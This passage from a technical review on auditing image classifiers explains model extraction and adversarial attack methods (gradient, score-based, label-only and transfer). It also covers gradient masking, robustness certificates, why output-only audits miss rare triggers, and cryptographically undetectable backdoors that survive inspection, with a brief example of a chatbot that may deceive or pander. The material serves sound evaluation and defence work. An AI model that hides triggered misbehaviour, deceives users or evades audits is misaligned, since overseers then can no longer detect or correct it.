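*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 61 studies, describes more recent work on a larger scale. One team extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another built a tool, DeMistify, that could reuse the models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps. Reuse here means running a model outside its app, which the review classes as black-box stealing. An attacker who can do this can query the model without limit but may not have its weights.

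Some owners compile the model into machine code, which is much harder to read than an ordinary model file. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, tested this protection on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models. They recovered nearly identical models from all 88 programs that stored the weights at ordinary precision. The other 8 stored the weights in a compressed form, and the models recovered from them were only roughly equivalent, with an average accuracy of 72%. An attacker could still use a rough copy as a stand-in for the original, and it would probably work better than a model trained from scratch. The study used test programs rather than released products, so it shows what is technically possible but not how many real products are exposed.

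The review also found a mismatch between attacks and defences. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but none of the 44 defence papers dealt with them. Half of the defence papers were about preventing theft of the model. The review covered only research on models running on devices, and there are general methods for making classifiers more robust. Still, the mismatch suggests that people who protect on-device models concentrate on keeping them secret and do little to prepare for attacks on models that are no longer secret.

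So the first premise holds well for models that owners ship to users, and trivially for open weights. It has much weaker support for hosted models. Carlini and colleagues extracted only one layer, so an attacker would need a leak or a break-in to get the rest. The hospital's program falls between these cases. It runs on the hospital's own computer, like a model on a phone, but none of these studies tested medical software, which may be better encrypted.

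### Whether real attackers work this way

These studies show what researchers can do, but there are good reasons to think that most criminals don't bother to do the same.

Gilmer and colleagues object to an assumption made in more than fifty papers on defences, that the attacker receives a random photograph and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on his side and don't mind. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The limit on brightness changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most photographs it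 changes many brightness values by far more than 8/255.

This is a serious problem for the threat model in the table. The dishonest clinic could change the lighting, draw on the skin with a pen or send a photograph of another patient's suspicious mark. In the last case, the classifier answers correctly and the clinic still gets paid. Robust accuracy does not measure the insurer's exposure to this trick, however much access the tester has.

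Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of how attacks happen. In a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures, a search for "evasion" returned two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed how the company's name looked or left it out, all of which can be done without a gradient.

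They admit that they can't be certain, since nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. The study may also have missed the best attacks, because only uncertain pages went to the analysts, and a highly successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was safe. But other known cases look similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud.

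Real systems also have other defences in front of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier evaluates the content. The first check stops rapid repeated queries, which most attacks depend on when the attacker doesn't have the weights. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check caught it.

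The number of queries may not be the main constraint. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608. But the winners were two professional researchers who finished on the last of 42 days, partly because they had waited to see how few queries the others would use. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. For the clinic in the example, a week of an expert's time may be a tighter limit than 1,000 queries.

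Recent work has added to the doubts. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial cloud services. They did worse than in earlier papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the paper attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and the paper considers simple blind changes to network traffic a more practical attack.

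Defenders of gradient-based testing can accept most of this. Their main reply is that the gradient is a measuring tool, which helps a tester quickly find weaknesses that an attacker may find more slowly without it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this argument. It describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step, and assumes that this attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy as one with gradients. This assumption is plausible, but random search can be far too slow when the budget is small.

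They can also point out that past incidents are a weak guide to future ones. Criminals use blurred logos because blurred logos work, and may switch to something better once detectors learn to handle them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in the future, and that researchers can legitimately study attackers with perfect knowledge. They mainly argue that a company with a limited security budget should deal with the likely attacks first.

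I think the argument for more access holds despite these objections, but only for a fixed set of allowed changes. A tester with the weights can stand in for weaker attackers who keep to that set, but the weights don't help with other changes, because a search over changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover cropped photographs. The hospital's auditor should therefore also test cropping, blur, pen marks and different lighting. These tests need only labels, so the auditor can run them on the encrypted file without the software company's help.

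## Measuring robustness with gradients, scores or labels

Whatever access a tester has, the question about each photograph is the same: can any allowed change make the classifier give a wrong answer? It helps to follow one number, the margin, which is the lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one:

$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c.$$

For the hospital photograph, the margin is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. An attack searches for an allowed change that brings the margin below zero. A tester with gradients can compute which way to move each brightness value to lower the margin. A tester with all the scores can measure the margin but has to find the right direction by trial and error. A tester with only the label can tell only whether the margin is positive or negative.

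Most of the experiments below use one of three public image collections: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as the hospital's, in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Many of the query counts date from 2017 to 2019, and newer attacks need fewer queries.

### Following the gradient

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule, which in the notation used here is

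$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

$L$ is a loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse, and $-m$ can be used for it. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope in the gradient $\nabla_x L$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

Here is one step of size 2/255 for three of the 3,072 brightness values:

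| Value before (0 to 255) | Slope of the margin | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 98 |
| 200 | −0.01 | 202 |
| 1 | +0.02 | 0, because brightness cannot be negative |

Each of these changes lowers the margin by less than a thousandth. But if the typical slope is 0.02 in size, as in the earlier example, all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 3,072 × 0.02 × 2/255, or 0.48. The margin falls from 1.0 to 0.52, then 0.04, then −0.45. The label changes at the third step, when no value has moved by more than 6/255. In a real classifier the slopes change along the way, so the tester recomputes them at every step.

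A search like this can get stuck. To see how often it did, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out a few isolated points that PGD misses. They also trained classifiers on the adversarial examples PGD produced, a defence called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 46% accurate under PGD with a limit of 8/255.

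### Estimating the gradient from scores

A tester without access to gradients can measure each slope separately. The tester raises one brightness value by a small amount $h$, queries the classifier, lowers the value by $h$ instead, queries again, and divides the difference between the two margins by $2h$. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value, about twice as many as the one-sided version mentioned earlier, but it is more accurate. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. At a twentieth of a second per query, that is more than four hours, and PGD may need dozens of gradients for one photograph.

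Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, got round this by changing all the values at once, in random directions. Their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x + \sigma\delta_i).$$

$F$ is the score that the tester wants to raise, such as the probability of a chosen wrong answer. Each $\delta_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each brightness value, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. When $\sigma$ is small, $F(x+\sigma\delta)$ is roughly $F(x) + \sigma\, g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the true gradient. If the tester multiplies this by $\delta/\sigma$ and averages over many draws, the $F(x)$ term averages to zero and the other term averages to $g$, because the random numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Ilyas and colleagues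 drew the directions in opposite pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, which makes the $F(x)$ terms cancel exactly.

They used 50 queries per estimate, in 25 opposite pairs. Finite differences would have taken 536,406 queries, because their images had 299 × 299 pixels. Each estimate is very poor. By a rough calculation, the angle between it and the true gradient is over 89 degrees, and at 90 degrees it would be useless. But on average the estimate has a small component in the right direction, and these components accumulate over a few hundred small steps.

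They tested this on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The attack had to produce one particular wrong answer without moving any value by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 255-step scale:

| What each query returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last case they had no score to estimate a gradient from, so they made a substitute by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still gave the chosen label.

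The cost of these queries depends on where the model runs. One hosted image classifier at the time charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that price, the median attack would have cost less than $30 if the attacker could see all the scores and about $6,500 if they could see only labels. Someone with the hospital's encrypted file could run 2.7 million queries in about a day and a half at no charge.

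### Random search

A tester with scores doesn't need to estimate the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random colour shift at the edge of the allowed range. It then shifts the colours of a randomly placed square to a random extreme and queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen and undoes it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

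They tested this on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, counting any wrong answer as a success. The attack failed on 0.3% of images for one classifier and on practically none for the other two. For one classifier the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. The shape of the changes also matters. On another classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

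These low numbers come from classifiers with no defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust. They ran the attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries each time, or up to a million queries per image. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.25%, and the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 88.13%. A tester with scores can therefore get almost the same result as one with gradients, but may need so many queries that the test is practical only for someone running the model on their own machine.

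### Walking along the boundary with labels

When a query returns only a label, small changes to a correctly classified photograph usually leave the label unchanged and so reveal nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start with an image that the classifier already labels differently. This can be random noise or, to get a particular wrong label, a real photograph from that class. Their Boundary Attack then moves the image towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong.

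In each step, the attack first makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, and queries the classifier. If the label is still wrong, it tries a short move towards the original and queries again. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

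On an ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to find its smallest change. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed 7 runs of the model and 37 gradient computations. The Boundary Attack's changes were slightly larger than DeepFool's but smaller than those of another gradient-based attack. A tester who only needs a change that nobody would notice, rather than the smallest possible one, can stop much earlier.

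The Boundary Attack throws away moves that make the label correct again, although they also carry information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them. Their attack first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a wrongly classified image and a correctly classified one. At the boundary the margin is zero, so even a tiny change can tip the label either way. The attack tries $B$ tiny random changes $\delta u_b$, records $\phi = +1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct, and computes

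$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

This average points roughly in the direction of the gradient, even though the attack has never seen a score. It takes a step that way, returns to the boundary and repeats, starting with 100 random changes per round and using more later. (They also subtract the average of the $\phi$ values to reduce noise.)

For each query budget, the table gives the median size of the largest change to any brightness value, in steps on the 255-step scale. These classifiers were also undefended.

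| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a particular wrong answer | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| ImageNet, any wrong answer | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| ImageNet, a particular wrong answer | 84 | 56 | 23 |

The dishonest clinic in the earlier threat model needs a particular wrong answer, may change each value by 8 steps, and has 1,000 queries per photograph. If the hospital's classifier behaved like this CIFAR-10 classifier, the clinic would fail on most photographs with 1,000 queries but succeed on more than half with 5,000. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the hospital's program has three, which probably makes the clinic's task easier. Because the result depends on the number of queries, an auditor shouldn't report that a classifier resisted an attack without giving that number. The number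 also goes out of date. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) reports that by 2021 one label-only attack could produce an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer.

### Borrowing the gradient from another model

A tester can also search without querying the target, by running PGD on a substitute classifier and then trying the results on the target. Such transfer attacks work because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. If the tester can query the target beforehand, they can build a better substitute by replacing the training images' original labels with the target's answers.

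Transfer attacks usually find fewer weaknesses than gradient attacks do. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues was right on 46% of images under PGD, a gradient attack, and on more than 64% under transfer attacks. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer transfer even less well. In an earlier experiment that Ilyas and colleagues describe, only 18% of such examples fooled a commercial classifier, even though the testers used several substitute models to make them.

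*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports higher rates for medical images in a comparison of two common designs of image classifier. Attacks on convolutional networks succeeded about 94% of the time with full access and between 75% and 79% by transfer. For vision transformers, the rates were close to 100% with full access and about 92% by transfer. The hospital's auditor could therefore learn a good deal from a transfer attack, especially if the program is similar to a model the auditor can train.

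Transfer attacks can also reveal defences that add little security. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences using substitute models trained on up to 100% of the target's training data. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

Testers can combine a substitute model with queries. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks in 14,950 evaluations, and found that score-based attacks were more efficient when a substitute guided them. Photographs far from the decision boundary took more queries with every type of query-based attack. A tester limited to a few queries will therefore tend to find the fragile photographs first, and will count many of the others as robust because the queries ran out.

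### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

A photograph is robust if its margin stays positive under the worst allowed change. An attack finds some change $\delta_{\text{attack}}$, which may not be the worst, so

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} m(x+\delta) \;\le\; m(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}).$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the left-hand side must be too, and the tester has shown that the photograph is not robust. If the right-hand side is positive, the left-hand side could have either sign. The tester still counts the photograph as correct, which is why the result is an upper bound for the photographs tested. (Extending the result to new photographs adds ordinary sampling error, about ten percentage points either way for a test set of 100.)

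Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a photograph as correct only if it survives all of them. In the earlier example, the hospital's classifier got 90 of 100 photographs right and a gradient-based attack broke 35 of those, which left 55%. Suppose a score-based attack breaks 30, including 4 that survived the gradient-based attack. Together the two attacks break 39, so the bound falls to 51%. If testers reported only the separate results, 55% and 60%, readers couldn't tell that just 51% of the photographs survive both attacks.

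Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity". Nobody can compute it directly, but testers can ask whether their attack would have found adversarial examples if any existed. The designers of one prize-winning defence, which cleaned images before classifying them, used an attack that would not have found them, because it targeted the classifier without the cleaning step. In a repeat of that test, the defended classifier's accuracy was 75%, but it dropped to 0% when Uesato and colleagues computed gradients through the cleaning step as well.

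A failed attack is better evidence when very different attacks give similar results. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under an attack that used only scores. On just 0.2% of images, the score-based attack succeeded and PGD failed. Similarly, the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy under attack of a little over 89% in 2017, and many attempts by other researchers lowered it by only about one percentage point. These bounds are probably close to the true values, though neither result is a proof.

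Recent gains against well-studied defences are also small. *SDM* (2026) introduces a gradient-based attack and reports success rates 1.37% higher than PGD's and 0.80% higher than an improved PGD's under a limit on the largest change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares new combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, a widely used bundle that includes Square Attack. Under the same type of limit, both scored above 99.5% for each of four classifiers on its index of how close an attack comes to the optimum. But for some pairs of defences, the one that ranked higher at AutoAttack's usual limit ranked lower at a larger one, much as Dong, Fu and colleagues found in 2019.

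### When gradients mislead

New defences can cause much larger errors in a gradient-based test through gradient masking, described earlier, which makes the gradients useless but leaves the weakness in place.

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, shows how this can happen. It trains a classifier with softmax at a high temperature, dividing every logit by a number such as 100, and then removes the division when the classifier is in use. Training compensates by producing logits about 100 times as large. In the hospital example, they would be 200, 100 and −100 instead of 2, 1 and −1. The probability of "suspicious" is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The slope of a loss based on that probability is zero, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in. The order of the logits hasn't changed, though, so the boundary between labels may be just as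 close as before.

The success rate of gradient-based attacks on classifiers trained with defensive distillation fell from almost 100% to 0.5%, but recovered once researchers used the logits instead of the probabilities. Brendel and colleagues showed that a tester with only labels could also have found that these classifiers were still vulnerable. Their Boundary Attack fooled distilled MNIST classifiers with changes to the images about as small as those needed for ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the squared size of the changes roughly doubled but was still tiny.

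Scores can also reveal masking. The MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues resists changes with a limit on the largest one, but Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with a limit on their total size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). They set this limit at 2.0 and gave each score-based attack 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Information used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one starting point | Gradients | 79.6% |
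| PGD, 100 starting points | Gradients | 59.8% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 95.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 87.6% |
| Bandits | Scores | 80.1% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.7% |

All six figures are valid upper bounds for the same classifier. A tester who had run only PGD would have reported at least 60%, although the true figure was 17% or less. But the other three score-based attacks did worse than PGD, so switching from gradients to scores is not enough. The attack also has to suit the classifier and the type of limit.

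Uesato and colleagues had a similar result with PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts each image to look more like the training data before classifying it. It makes many adjustments in sequence, which makes the gradients vanish. In their tests, PixelDefend was 75% accurate against the strongest attack its designers had used, but 10% accurate against an attack that estimated the gradient from scores.

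*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes of useless gradients: operations without a proper slope, such as rounding; randomness inside the defence; and very long chains of computation, as in PixelDefend. The paper also lists warning signs: a single large step works better than many small ones, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Success should also rise as the perturbation limit grows, and reach 100% when there is no limit. A tester with only labels can check these last two points and try random guessing, but cannot make the comparisons with gradient attacks.

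One of the nine defences in that study, thermometer encoding, showed such a sign in its designers' own results. It replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones, which destroys the gradients. With adversarial training added, the designers reported 80% accuracy under an attack with full access, but only 67% under a transfer attack, which should have been weaker. A gradient attack that replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation reduced accuracy to 30%.

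In the medical figures above, widening the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 barely changed the success rates, which may be another warning sign. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* interprets this as evidence that the size of a change and the success of an attack measure different things. The rates could also have stayed flat because the classifiers are so fragile that 2/255 is already enough for almost every image. But then an attack with full access should get close to 100% at 32/255, and for convolutional networks it stayed at about 94%. In *SDM*, by contrast, PGD's success against a defended classifier rose from about 32% at 4/255 to over 99% at 24/255.

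Attacks without gradients can also miss weaknesses. They can fail against a classifier that rounds its scores, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that they often fail against models that respond randomly, since the tester can't tell whether a score moved because of the latest change or by chance. A tester with the weights can average the gradient over several random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients* used ten draws to reduce one randomised defence to 0% accuracy. Without the weights, a tester can average repeated queries instead, but this multiplies a query count that may already be in the thousands.

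As Schwinn and colleagues found, stronger tests have often lowered the reported robustness of language models too.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular photograph can alter the label a classifier gives it. The share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. Most methods for producing certificates need the classifier's weights.

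A simple method follows ranges of numbers, instead of single numbers, through the model. Suppose an activation equals $2a - 3b$, and the allowed changes let $a$ vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The activation then lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The tester repeats this for every activation in every layer. If the lowest possible logit for "suspicious" is above the highest possible logits for the other answers, the label cannot change.

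The ranges tend to be wider than necessary because the calculation assumes every activation can reach its extreme independently of the rest. Many photographs therefore get no certificate even though no successful change exists. Other methods search for the exact worst case, but this is practical mainly for small networks. As Uesato and colleagues explain, developers can also train a model so that the easily computed bound stays close to the true value. A tester who receives a finished model can't do this without changing it.

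A tester who has the weights can calculate both a lower and an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. If the range calculation certifies 20 of the 100 hospital photographs and 51 survive every attack tried, robust accuracy on that test set is between 20% and 51%.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate from labels alone. The tester adds random noise to a photograph many times, queries the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority label stays the same under any change whose total size is less than

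$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound (above one half) on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The tester estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, a chance that more queries can reduce.

Suppose the auditor runs the encrypted file on 1,000 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.25$, and 950 are labelled "suspicious". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 92%, so $R$ is about 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.35. Changing all 3,072 brightness values by $\varepsilon$ produces a change of total size $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4\,\varepsilon$. The certificate therefore covers changes of up to 1.6 steps per value on the 255-step scale, far fewer than the 8 steps in the threat model.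 Even if all 1,000 copies had been labelled "suspicious", the certificate would cover fewer than three steps.

More noise can extend the guarantee, but only if the classifier still recognises the photographs. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the noise already has a typical size of 64 steps, and a classifier that has never seen such images may do badly on them. Developers usually train the classifier on noisy images to prevent this, but the auditor can't do that with an encrypted file.

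The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to the program's answer to a single photograph. To benefit from it, the hospital would have to run the same 1,000 noisy queries for every patient. At a twentieth of a second per query, that would take about 50 seconds per photograph. If the hospital kept using the program in the normal way, the auditor would have certified a classifier that the hospital doesn't use.

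## What tests of outputs alone cannot establish

An auditor may need to look for more than adversarial examples. The hospital might also ask whether its classifier fails on a rare kind of photograph, or whether someone has tampered with it. A chatbot's users might want to know whether it deceives them. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can answer such questions rigorously from outputs alone. Later work supports most of their argument, but also shows that an auditor who has the weights can still miss a lot.

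### The case against output-only audits

Testers can't try every possible input, so they choose the ones they expect to matter and can miss failures they didn't think of. Outputs also don't show which part of a system caused a failure. An owner who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none does.

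They also argue that internal access gives testers tools that queries can't replace. Testers can run stronger attacks and fine-tune the model. They can also change the activations directly instead of the input, which may bring out a failure whose trigger nobody would guess, and look inside the model for information it has encoded about its user.

Their example is a chatbot that may adjust its answers to please conservatives or liberals. A tester with only the outputs can pose as each kind of user, ask the same questions and compare the replies, but this covers only the questions asked. A tester with the activations can try to train a detector that identifies the kind of user from them. If the detector fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be acting on them. This is better evidence, but a better detector might still succeed. A detector that works doesn't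 prove much either, since a chatbot can register a user's politics without pandering to them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least tests of outputs, because they work on any type of model and examine the system's actual behaviour, which documents can't show. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since output tests can be necessary without being sufficient.

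### Counting tests for a rare failure

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, put numbers on the problem of untested inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only on certain inputs, called triggers, and a randomly chosen test input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$ (here a probability, not the limit on brightness changes). One test misses with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent tests all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Since $1-\varepsilon$ is never more than $e^{-\varepsilon}$,

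$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

A tester who wants to see the misbehaviour with probability $1-\eta$ needs the chance of missing it to be at most $\eta$. Setting $e^{-m\varepsilon} \le \eta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a trigger that turns up once in 100,000 test inputs, the chances are:

| Random tests | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
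|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Srivastava presents the formula as the number of tests required, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. The difference hardly matters, because for 95% the formula gives 299,574 tests and the exact minimum is 299,572.

The hospital's auditor could run 300,000 photographs through the encrypted file in about four hours. Finding 300,000 different photographs with known diagnoses is harder, and without the diagnoses the auditor can't tell which labels are wrong. With a chatbot, someone has to grade the replies.

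If 10,000 random tests turn up no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day at that rate.

Triggers may also be much more common in real use than in the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker has hardly tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Write $\delta$ for the frequency of triggers in real use, and $L$ for how much worse the average result is on triggers than elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now compare a safe model with one that differs from it only on triggers. The average harm they do in use differs by at least $\delta L$. But with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ no test hits a trigger, and the tester then sees the same answers from both. Any estimate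 of the harm must be too high for the safe model or too low for the other. Srivastava proves that for at least one of them the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a fifth of real inputs are triggers ($\delta = 0.2$), and one model always fails on them ($L = 1$) while the other never fails. Their true failure rates are 20% and zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.045, so the tester's estimate for one of the two models will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

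Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help a tester if the triggers are scattered at random, because every new query still has the same chance of hitting one. Srivastava's bound for this case is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$. With the numbers above, it is about two in a million, which is not very alarming. The bound applies to failures that are as rare in use as in the tests.

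A failure can be constant in use yet nearly invisible to every tester only if somebody arranges it. In Srivastava's third construction, each input has two halves, and the model misbehaves when the halves match according to a secret rule. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use can make the halves match every time, but an outsider with any practical number of queries will almost never produce a match. The construction relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Cryptographers believe such functions exist but have not proved it. The construction also requires that the tester can't compute the rule, because a tester who extracted it from the weights could start from one half of an input, compute the matching half, and trigger the misbehavior at will.

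All three bounds assume that the model's outputs on other inputs show no sign of the problem. They describe the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Many real failures do leave signs in other outputs. For example, the attacks in the previous section find adversarial examples much faster than random sampling would, because the margin shrinks gradually as the attack gets closer to one.

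Srivastava also proves that a tester with internal access can get past the barrier by using a detector that reads from inside the model whether a trigger is present. The number of samples needed then depends on the detector's accuracy rather than on $\varepsilon$. But the comparison is uneven, because this tester also receives inputs from real use. If a fifth of those inputs are triggers, a tester who had them but saw only outputs would have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger within about 15 queries. Much of the advantage therefore comes from having the right inputs, which the hospital could provide without the owner's help.

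### Backdoors that survive inspection

Srivastava's construction builds on earlier work about model builders who can't be trusted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to change so that the program always approves them.

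Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that others can check. In the hospital's classifier, roughly, an added part would read the lowest binary digit of each brightness value as a signature on the rest of the photograph, and change the label if the signature is valid. There are 3,072 of these digits, and a common type of signature needs only 512. The key holder can trigger the change with any photograph by moving each value by at most one step on the 255-step scale, which makes almost no visible difference. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, and examples of working triggers wouldn't help them do so. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, provided the signature scheme is secure.

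A tester who can see the weights might find this backdoor, since checking a signature takes unusual machinery. The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes many weighted sums of the input with random weights, takes the cosine of each sum, and trains only the layer that combines the cosines. The attacker draws the random weights so that they look ordinary but follow a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the total changes sign and the answer flips. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems on which modern cryptography relies.

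The result also limits robustness certificates. If someone could plant such a backdoor in a training method that normally produces perfectly robust classifiers, the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. A certificate would still be valid, because it is a proof about a particular model. But no efficient method could certify the honestly trained classifiers, because a method that did would fail to certify the backdoored one and so reveal the difference.

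Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. With the company's cooperation, the customer can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. Further training is another option, but the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows how large the triggering changes are, though an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it.

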